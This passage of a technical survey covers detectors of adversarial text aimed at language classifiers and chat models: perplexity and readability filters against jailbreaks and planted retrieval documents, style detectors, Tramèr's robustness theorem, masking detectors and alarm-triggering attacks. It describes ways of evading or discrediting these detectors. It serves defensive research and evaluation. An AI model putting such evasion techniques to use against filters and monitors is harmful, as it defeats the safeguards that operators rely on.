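| Detector | DR, ordinary attack | DR, stronger attack | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, stronger attack |
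|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 64.0 | 31.2 | 88.0 | 81.9 |
| RDE | 62.9 | 31.9 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Word frequency (FGWS) | 62.9 | 61.8 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 | 41.9 | 72.4 | 80.6 |

The confidence row is a real example of a matched average. Yin and colleagues chose the 90% requirement so that adversarial texts would have about the same average confidence as normal ones, yet confidence still separates the two with an AUC of 81.9. This is probably because the two sets of confidence scores are spread differently. If most normal reviews have confidence close to 100% and a few have very low confidence, while the adversarial texts cluster just above 90%, the averages can match even though a typical normal review has higher confidence. This would also explain why the detection rate halved, since a threshold set at a 10% false positive rate catches only texts with confidence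 as low as that of the least confident tenth of normal reviews.

RDE became much weaker, with its F1 score falling to 45, but it was still far better than chance. Random guessing at a 10% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 17. Yin and colleagues describe RDE's result as worse than random guessing because they compare it with a coin toss, which has an F1 of 50 but flags half of all normal texts.

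They also examined the texts that their own detector, ADDMU, missed. They asked people to label BAE's ordinary rewrites of SST-2 reviews, and the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the rewrites that ADDMU got wrong, compared with 13.6% of those it got right. The gap was smaller for TextFooler, at 36.0% against 12.9%. In one BAE rewrite, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen", so the victim model was right to label the review negative. Some of the adversarial text that seems undetectable is therefore ordinary text whose correct label has changed.

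### Text that is too probable

Perplexity filters usually have only an upper threshold, because strange wording raises perplexity. An attack that keeps minimising perplexity can produce text that is more probable than normal text.

A biased coin shows why this is abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a report of that sequence would still be suspicious. It turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence contains around ten tails. All heads has a perplexity of 1.11, while typical sequences are near 1.38.

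Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the reason why generative models sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data. Normal inputs belong to what information theory calls the typical set, which need not include the most probable inputs. A detector should therefore test whether an input's likelihood is a usual one, and not just whether it is high enough. For perplexity, this means flagging a text if

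$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) < \tau_{low} \quad\text{or}\quad \log \mathrm{PPL}(x) > \tau_{high}.$$

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses a two-sided test of this kind on images. Its false positive rate is the share of training samples that fall outside the two thresholds, so false positives from both sides count toward the same rate. A defender who accepts 5% false positives and splits them evenly between the two sides has to move the upper threshold from the 95th percentile of normal text to the 97.5th, which lets through some gibberish that the one-sided filter would have caught.

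Attacks on chat models can overshoot, producing text with lower perplexity than normal user prompts. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a perplexity of 12 for its attack text, compared with a median of 126 for normal prompts. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) found that minimising perplexity led to text that a language model rated as probable but that looked nonsensical or repetitive to people.

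Overshoot also occurs in machine-text detection. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained three language models to prefer whichever of two answers a detector rated as more human. The detector's AUC fell from 65 to 35, meaning that it now usually ranked machine text as more human than text written by people. Reversing its scores would bring the AUC back to 65, so the attack had reversed the signal without removing it.

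Adding a lower perplexity threshold, to flag text that is too predictable, catches only careless attackers. In R&R, for instance, the perplexity term has no further effect once a rewrite is as probable as the original sentence, so the search gains nothing by making it more probable. A two-sided filter would also flag more legitimate text that is very predictable, such as form letters and well-known quotations.

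### Probable text that nobody can read

A defender can also measure directly what perplexity only approximates. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, built a filter that asks GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5. They compared it with a perplexity filter on the output of BEAST, an earlier attack that produces low-perplexity text, and then on the output of their own attack, which optimises readability too. They set each filter's threshold to catch 80% of the attack texts and measured how many legitimate texts it flagged:

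| Type of attack text | BEAST, perplexity filter | BEAST, readability filter | Readable attack, perplexity filter | Readable attack, readability filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents planted for a chat model to retrieve | 13.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 99.0% | 5.0% | 99.0% | 25.0% |
| Prompts that must also pass a safety classifier | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |

On BEAST's prompts, the readability filter worked well, but the perplexity filter was useless. At the threshold where it flagged 80% of the jailbreak prompts, it also flagged 99% of legitimate ones. This is another sign of overshoot, since the remaining fifth of the jailbreak prompts had lower perplexity than almost all legitimate prompts. A filter that flagged prompts below that threshold instead of above it would catch that fifth with a 1% false positive rate.

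The readability filter got much worse once the attack optimised for readability, even though the attack judged readability with a smaller model than GPT-4o. The perplexity filter then became more effective than the readability filter on planted documents. For prompts, readability still separated the texts better than perplexity, but it flagged a fifth or a quarter of legitimate prompts, which is far too many for most services.

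In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues generated texts at seven levels of the smaller model's readability score and had GPT-4o and three student volunteers rate them. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 0.30 to 3.55 and the students' from 1.55 to 4.22. Optimising the score therefore made the text more readable to people and did not just exploit a quirk of the smaller model. Optimising perplexity often did not make text more readable to people.

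### Style and repeated observations

The language models that Rivera Soto and colleagues trained against one detector remained easy to identify by writing style. Their style detector embeds texts so that those by the same author are close together, whatever the subject, and compares each text with 100 known examples of the model's writing. Its AUC fell only from 97 to 96 after the training, and was also 96 after the models were trained against the style detector itself.

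The known examples help this detector, but they can explain only part of its performance. A control detector that had the same 100 examples but compared texts by meaning instead of style reached an AUC of only about 66. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that training a model to look less like a machine gives it no particular human style to move towards.

Imitating a human style without regard to other detectors can make text easier for them to catch. One existing style-transfer program lowered the style detector's AUC from 98 to 87 but raised that of Binoculars, a detector based on token probabilities, from 79 to 92. So Rivera Soto and colleagues built an attack that imitates a chosen author while also evading a detector trained on the attack's own output. None of the nine detectors they tested worked well against it when given a single text.

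Several texts from the same source can still reveal a difference that is too small to see in one. Suppose adversarial texts score 0.2 standard deviations higher than normal ones on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC for one text is about 56. The average over 50 independent texts varies only a seventh as much, and the AUC for such averages is about 84. (This wouldn't help with the invented reviews at the start of the section, where the averages agree. A defender would have to compare the spread instead.)

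In the experiments, five Reddit comments were enough to detect the models trained against a single detector, while the combined attack was still hard to detect from 50. On blogs, which the combined attack was not trained on, five texts were enough to detect it. A site that stores its users' reviews could pool them for detection, but a service that receives one anonymous message cannot.

### Trained detectors

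Nearly all the text detectors discussed so far learn only what normal text looks like, while a trained discriminator also learns from examples of the text it is meant to detect. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) found that after detectors were retrained on machine output, machine text imitating passages from their human training data fooled them at most 0.6% of the time.

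An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts, estimates

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{adv}(x)}{p_{adv}(x) + p_{ID}(x)},$$

where $p_{adv}$ is the distribution of the adversarial training texts and $p_{ID}$ is that of normal texts. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.001 under normal data and 0.009 under adversarial data. An OOD detector uses only the first number, so with a cut-off of 0.0005 it accepts the text, but the discriminator gives the text a 90% chance of being adversarial. Making the text resemble normal data is not enough to fool the discriminator if the text still resembles known attacks even more.

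A discriminator has the opposite weakness. When a text is unlike anything in either class, its probability under each class is tiny, and the training data barely constrain the ratio of the two. A new kind of attack can exploit this, whereas an OOD detector should flag such a text. Yoo and colleagues used 80 adversarial texts, which is a small step from OOD detection towards a discriminator.

### Combining detectors

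Attacks that lower one detection score often raise another, so the obvious defence is to run several detectors and flag a text if any of them does. This helps more when the detectors catch different texts. On SST-2, RDE caught 31.9% of the adversarial texts from the stronger TextFooler attack and FGWS caught 61.8%, so together they would catch between 61.8% and 93.7%.

The pair would also wrongly flag between 10% and 20% of normal texts. To keep the total within 10%, the defender might limit each detector to 5%, but then each one catches fewer attacks. Adding the second detector helps only if it catches more new attacks than the first one misses because of its stricter threshold. That is more likely for two detectors that respond to different things, such as embeddings and word frequency, than for RDE and confidence, which both weakened against the same attack.

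Combining the scores before applying a threshold can work better than combining the decisions. The scores have different scales, so ADDMU first converts each one to a p-value, the share of normal texts that look at least as suspicious. (Its two scores measure how the victim model's output varies when parts of the model or the text are switched off.) It then uses a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher, which multiplies the p-values. If the two scores are independent on normal text and the product is $k$, the combined p-value is

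$$q = k\,(1 - \ln k).$$

Suppose both p-values are 0.08. A defender who flags anything below 0.05 would accept the text on either score alone, but the product is 0.0064 and the combined p-value is 0.039, so the defender flags the text. Combining the scores can also lose a detection. If one p-value is 0.04 and the other is 0.9, the combined value is 0.16, and the text passes although the first score alone would have flagged it. An attacker can therefore offset a somewhat suspicious result on one score by making the text look very normal on the other.

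Combining the two scores improved detection, but usually only modestly. Yin and colleagues compared the combination with each score alone on 96 measurements, and the combination was best on 70. Against TextFooler on news items, it caught 99.2% of adversarial texts, compared with 98.9% for the better single score. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it caught 68.9%, compared with 65.1%. They set the threshold on the combined score to keep the false positive rate at 10%, so the gains added no false positives and the detector doesn't depend on the two scores being independent.

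On SST-2, the stronger TextFooler attack lowered ADDMU's detection rate only from 67.1% to 62.0%. However, Yin and colleagues had tuned ADDMU on adversarial texts, and the attacks did not target its scores. ADDMU is also slow because it runs the victim model 110 times per text on most tasks. An operator could save time by running it only on texts that a faster check flags, but would then miss any attack that the faster check didn't flag.

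## Detection against attackers who know the detector

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that withstands every alteration up to some size can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands every alteration up to half that size. This limits how much easier it can be to reject a suspicious text than to classify it correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the text said before the attack. The new classifier may be far too slow to use, but the result gives a way to check claims about detectors.

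### From a detector to a classifier

Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector attached, so that $f(x)$ is either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$. Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \leq \epsilon.$$

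The first condition counts a false alarm as a failure, so a system can't become robust by rejecting everything.

We can build a classifier $g$ that always gives a label. If $f$ accepts the input, $g$ copies its label. If $f$ rejects the input, $g$ searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that $f$ accepts and copies the label $f$ gives it. If there is none, $g$ guesses. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat x$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ away.

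1. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it.
3. The search may stop at some other accepted input $x'$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \leq \epsilon$, so $f$ must give $x'$ the label $y$ too.

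The new classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every input where the original system was robust at $\epsilon$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

For text, the distance can be the number of words that differ. Take a negative review of 20 words, each from its own group of six interchangeable words, and suppose that $f$ is robust to four substitutions. An attacker changes two words, and $f$ rejects the result. The new classifier then tries every text that differs from the rejected one in at most two words, of which there are

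$$1 + 20 \times 5 + 190 \times 25 = 4{,}851.$$

One text on the list is the original review. Any other text on the list differs from the original in at most four words, so $f$ either rejects that text or labels it "negative".

Tramèr calls this classifier inefficient because the same search over images is an intractable optimisation problem. A computer could run the search on a short text, but for a 160-word review with eight substitutions, it would have to cover more than $10^{18}$ candidate texts.

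A synonym of a word's synonym isn't always a synonym of the word itself. An attack might replace "dull" with "heavy", and "heavy" with "weighty", but not "dull" with "weighty". If a detector is robust only to direct substitutes, the search can reach texts outside that range, and the third step of the argument fails. Measuring distance by the number of synonym links between words restores the triangle inequality, but the detector then has to withstand words two links away from the original. The result also guarantees nothing for a detector that withstands only one substitution, since half of one rounds down to zero.

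Tramèr also proves the reverse: a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, though a slow one. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ to which the classifier gives a different label. The theorem covers any distance measure, but its proof requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Two texts that differ in three words have no halfway point, so a classifier robust to one substitution gives a detector robust to two, not three.

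### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published image detectors. Few papers report robustness in this strict sense, but a lower bound follows from three error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - (\text{false positives} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{errors on normal input}).$$

One detector for small colour photographs had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implied a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed, mostly by a wide margin, though a few gaps were small, such as 7% against 5%. For the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, one of the 12, the implied robust accuracy was at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best known classifier.

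Either these designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their detectors were weaker than they reported. Most had tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and later attacks broke several of the defences. One paper reported robustness to alterations larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest digit of another class. Proven results fit the theorem much better. The best provably robust classifier that Tramèr lists had 39% accuracy at a given distance, and a provably robust detector had 37% at twice that distance.

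The theorem doesn't produce inputs that evade a detector, and it can't show that any particular detector fails, because the classifier it implies might exist and merely be slow. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computation, and $g$ needs no more data than $f$, but this argument only makes such a classifier less plausible. A detector that misses a few evasive rewrites also fails Tramèr's strict definition of robustness, though it may still be very useful if an attacker needs a million queries to find one.

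### Masking words and measuring the response

Most text attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can undo them. Three recent detectors mask words and measure how the victim model responds.

Gradient-guided masking, by Zhang and colleagues, first computes how strongly each word's embedding affects the victim model's loss. It masks the top 30% of words one at a time, and RoBERTa, in its gap-filling form, suggests three words for each gap. The victim model classifies every repaired text. For a text of $n$ words, the score is

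$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of repaired texts with a different label}}{3n}.$$

A 20-word text gets 18 repairs, and if 12 of them change the label, the score is 12/60, or 0.2. Normal texts mostly score close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, four victim models and four attacks. With BERT as the victim and TextFooler as the attack, the F1 score was 98.1 on news items, 95.1 on long film reviews and about 87 on short ones. When they left the masks in place instead of filling them, F1 against the misspelling attack DeepWordBug fell from 93.9 to 88.9 on news items.

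Zhang and colleagues did not attack the detector itself. They argue that such an attack would take a lot of computation or might fail, because the gap-filling model has learned only normal language, which conflicts with the attacker's goal. That assumes adversarial text can't be normal. The score also counts only changed labels, so if an attack continues until the label stays wrong whichever single word the model replaces, the score is zero however odd the text is. Zhang and colleagues attribute their good results against TextFooler to its texts lying close to the classifier's decision boundary.

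*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* uses the embedding instead of the label. It averages the final embeddings of a text's tokens, masks the 20 words with the largest gradients one at a time, and records how far the average moves in cosine distance. A small neural network takes each word's importance and the resulting movement, in order, and classifies the text as normal or adversarial. Masking moved the embeddings of adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as those of normal ones. The ratio was almost the same for words chosen at random, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the replaced words.

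Accuracy averaged 88.5% across the 18 combinations of three datasets, two victim models and three attacks. The abstract reports over 85%, but five combinations, all with BERT-Attack, fell below that, the lowest at 75.5%. The network is trained on adversarial examples, and its performance also depends on which attack produced them. After training on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 of 94.3 on DeepWordBug but 64.9 on BERT-Attack, slightly less than flagging every text would score if half of them were adversarial.

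RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, needs neither gradients nor training on adversarial examples. It borrows ELECTRA, a public language model whose pre-training task was to spot tokens that another model had replaced. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement, and RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens together. It then compares the victim model's confidence $f(x)_c$ in its original answer $c$ with its confidence on the masked text $x^m$:

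$$s(x) = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2.$$

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After masking, BERT was 96% confident in the original label, so its confidence in "world news" fell by at least 50 points. That gives a score of at least 0.25, which is above the default threshold of 0.09.

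Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three datasets and four attacks, always with BERT as the victim model. RTD-Guard detected at least 96.3% of adversarial texts at a 10% false positive rate, and it outperformed every competing detector in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack.

| | Gradient-guided masking | GPS | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words masked | 30%, one at a time | 20, one at a time | 5 tokens, together |
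| Response measured | Changed labels | Movement of the embedding | Change in confidence |
| Needs the victim's gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs of the victim on a 40-word text | 37 | 21 | 2 |

None of the three papers reports an attack that optimises against its detector, or one that, like DA3, penalises unusual embeddings. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who searches only against the victim model. A better-informed attacker could run ELECTRA privately on every candidate and avoid words it marks as replaced, or could change so many words that the wrong label would remain even if five of the changes were lost. How well either approach would work is an open question.

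### Projecting embeddings back

A defender can move a text's embedding to where normal embeddings lie and classify it there, instead of rejecting the text. Nguyen and Luu do this with a generative adversarial network trained on the embeddings of normal texts. Because text embeddings form separate groups, the network's generator $G$ takes a cluster number $c$ as well as a list of random numbers $z$, and turns them into an embedding.

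For a new text with embedding $t$, another network picks the cluster $c_t$. The program draws several random $z$, generates an embedding from each, and passes the one closest to $t$ on to the classifier:

$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z, c_t) - t\|.$$

On long film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 44.2% and RoBERTa's from 1.0% to 66.8%, and accuracy on unmodified reviews hardly changed. The attacks could replace at most 10% of the words. When the generator lacked the clusters, RoBERTa's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 51.6% to 2.9%.

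The main experiments use standard attacks, with no term aimed at the projection. Projection helps only if the nearest normal embedding has the correct label. If an attack pushes a text deep into the wrong class, the nearest normal embedding is probably in that class too, and the projection would confirm the error. The random draws also mean that the same text can get slightly different scores from one query to the next. This may mislead a search that compares small differences between candidates, which could account for some of the measured robustness. Tramèr remarks that defences which use randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

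### Training a detector on attacks aimed at it

A defender can also attack the detector during training and teach it to recognise the results. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* does this for images with a method called RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate detector network. The detector trains first on ordinary attacks, then for 20 more rounds on images that orthogonal descent has optimised against both networks. RADAR generates new images as the detector changes, so the attack keeps adapting.

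Before the extra training, the detectors had an AUC of 100 against ordinary attacks, but most had an AUC near 0 against attacks that targeted them. Afterwards, the average AUC was 98 or 99 on all three datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 84–99% to 2% or less.

There are two reasons to doubt that the detectors are this robust. First, undetected success reached 17% under some smaller limits on alterations but was near zero under larger ones. Any image allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the search must have missed evasive images at the larger limits. Second, the paper interprets the attacker's loss levelling off after a few steps as a sign of robustness, but a search that had got stuck would produce the same curve.

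The other reason comes from Tramèr's calculation, by which the results on small colour photographs imply a robust accuracy of 81% to 89% at half the tested distance. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% for alterations half that size and 59% for slightly larger ones. Those figures date from 2022 or earlier, and better classifiers may have narrowed the gap since. Still, the training clearly stops the attacks that the detector trained on, which is useful if attackers use standard tools.

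### Attacks that trigger the alarm

An attacker may try to trigger the detector rather than evade it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that makes the detector flag a text while the classifier still labels it correctly. Moderators who keep finding that flagged texts were labeled correctly may stop trusting the detector, or its owner may switch it off.

The attack ranks words by how much the classifier depends on them, places a gap next to the most important one, and uses BERT to suggest words to fill it. It keeps a word that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If no word does, it keeps the one that raises the detector's score most and moves on to the next position. The attacker needs scores from both the classifier and the detector, but not their parameters.

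Rusert tested an insertion attack against three detectors on four datasets. FGWS is the word-frequency detector, WDR deletes each word in turn and learns from how the classifier's logits change, and UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation and checks whether the label changes. The attack reduced the share of texts that the detectors correctly left unflagged by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for each of the other two. The classifiers' accuracy rose by three to eight points because the attack rejects any insertion that causes a classification error. In the worst case on long film reviews, FGWS flagged 13.5% of the originals and 90.9% of the altered versions.

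Someone did tamper with these texts, so it is debatable whether these are false alarms. By the usual definition they are, because the classifier is right and the texts are therefore not adversarial examples. Three people who saw the text and both outputs agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by the ordinary attack PWWS, and 87% of unmodified texts. Their agreement with each other was only fair.

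A false positive rate measured on honest users doesn't predict how many alarms an operator will get when attackers trigger them deliberately. At a 1% false positive rate, a million normal messages produce 10,000 false alarms. If an attacker adds 10,000 messages and nine in ten trigger the detector, the total rises to 19,000 alarms with 1% more traffic. If the operator responds by raising the threshold, real attacks get through more easily, which may have been the attacker's aim. Limiting how many reviews a single account can trigger would help, as would setting the threshold on trusted text instead of recent traffic.

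Rusert's remedy is to ignore the detector when the classifier is confident. With a confidence cut-off of about 0.9 on news items, FGWS correctly classified 82.6% of RedHerring texts, up from 34.9%, while its accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. However, the stronger attacks of Yoo and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues continue until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong label, so this remedy would let most of their texts through unchecked.

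Retraining helped much less here than in the image experiments. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring texts, then attacked it again. With RoBERTa as the classifier, WDR's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.0% to 16.4%. But Rusert used one fixed set of attacks for retraining, whereas RADAR generates new ones throughout training.

### What a fair test must include

A fair test of a new detector needs an attacker who has its parameters and optimises against the detector and the victim model together. For text, one attack should continue until the classifier is confidently wrong, and another should run the detector on each candidate word before accepting it. The test should also include an attack that keeps several statistics normal at once, and should use more than one search method. As a simple check on the attacks, their success rate should never fall when the attacker may change more words,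 and it should approach 100% when there is no limit on changes, since the attacker could then submit an ordinary text from another class.

The main result should be the non-detectable attack success rate, reported alongside the false positive rate, with the threshold set in advance on separate normal text. Evaluators should check that the successful rewrites keep their correct label. If the detector was trained on adversarial examples, the test must include kinds of attack absent from its training data, or a drop like the one seen with GPS will go unnoticed.

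Designers should also use Tramèr's sum to work out what their results imply. For RTD-Guard on news items attacked by TextFooler, the rates of false positives (10%), missed attacks (2.5%) and ordinary errors (7.5%) add up to 20%. If that total held against every attack of the same size, it would imply that a classifier exists with at least 80% accuracy against half as many substitutions. Zhu and colleagues don't claim this, and text has no agreed benchmark to compare it with. For a rough comparison, BERT with Nguyen and Luu's projection had 50.0% accuracy on news items when TextFooler could change up to 30% of the words. On short texts, a designer could build the implied classifier and measure its accuracy directly.

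The test should include attempts to trigger the detector on correctly classified text and report how often they succeed. It should also report how many queries, how much computation and how many changed words an attack needs with and without the detector. An operator may want to keep a detector that an informed attacker can always evade eventually, if evading it takes a hundred times as many queries.
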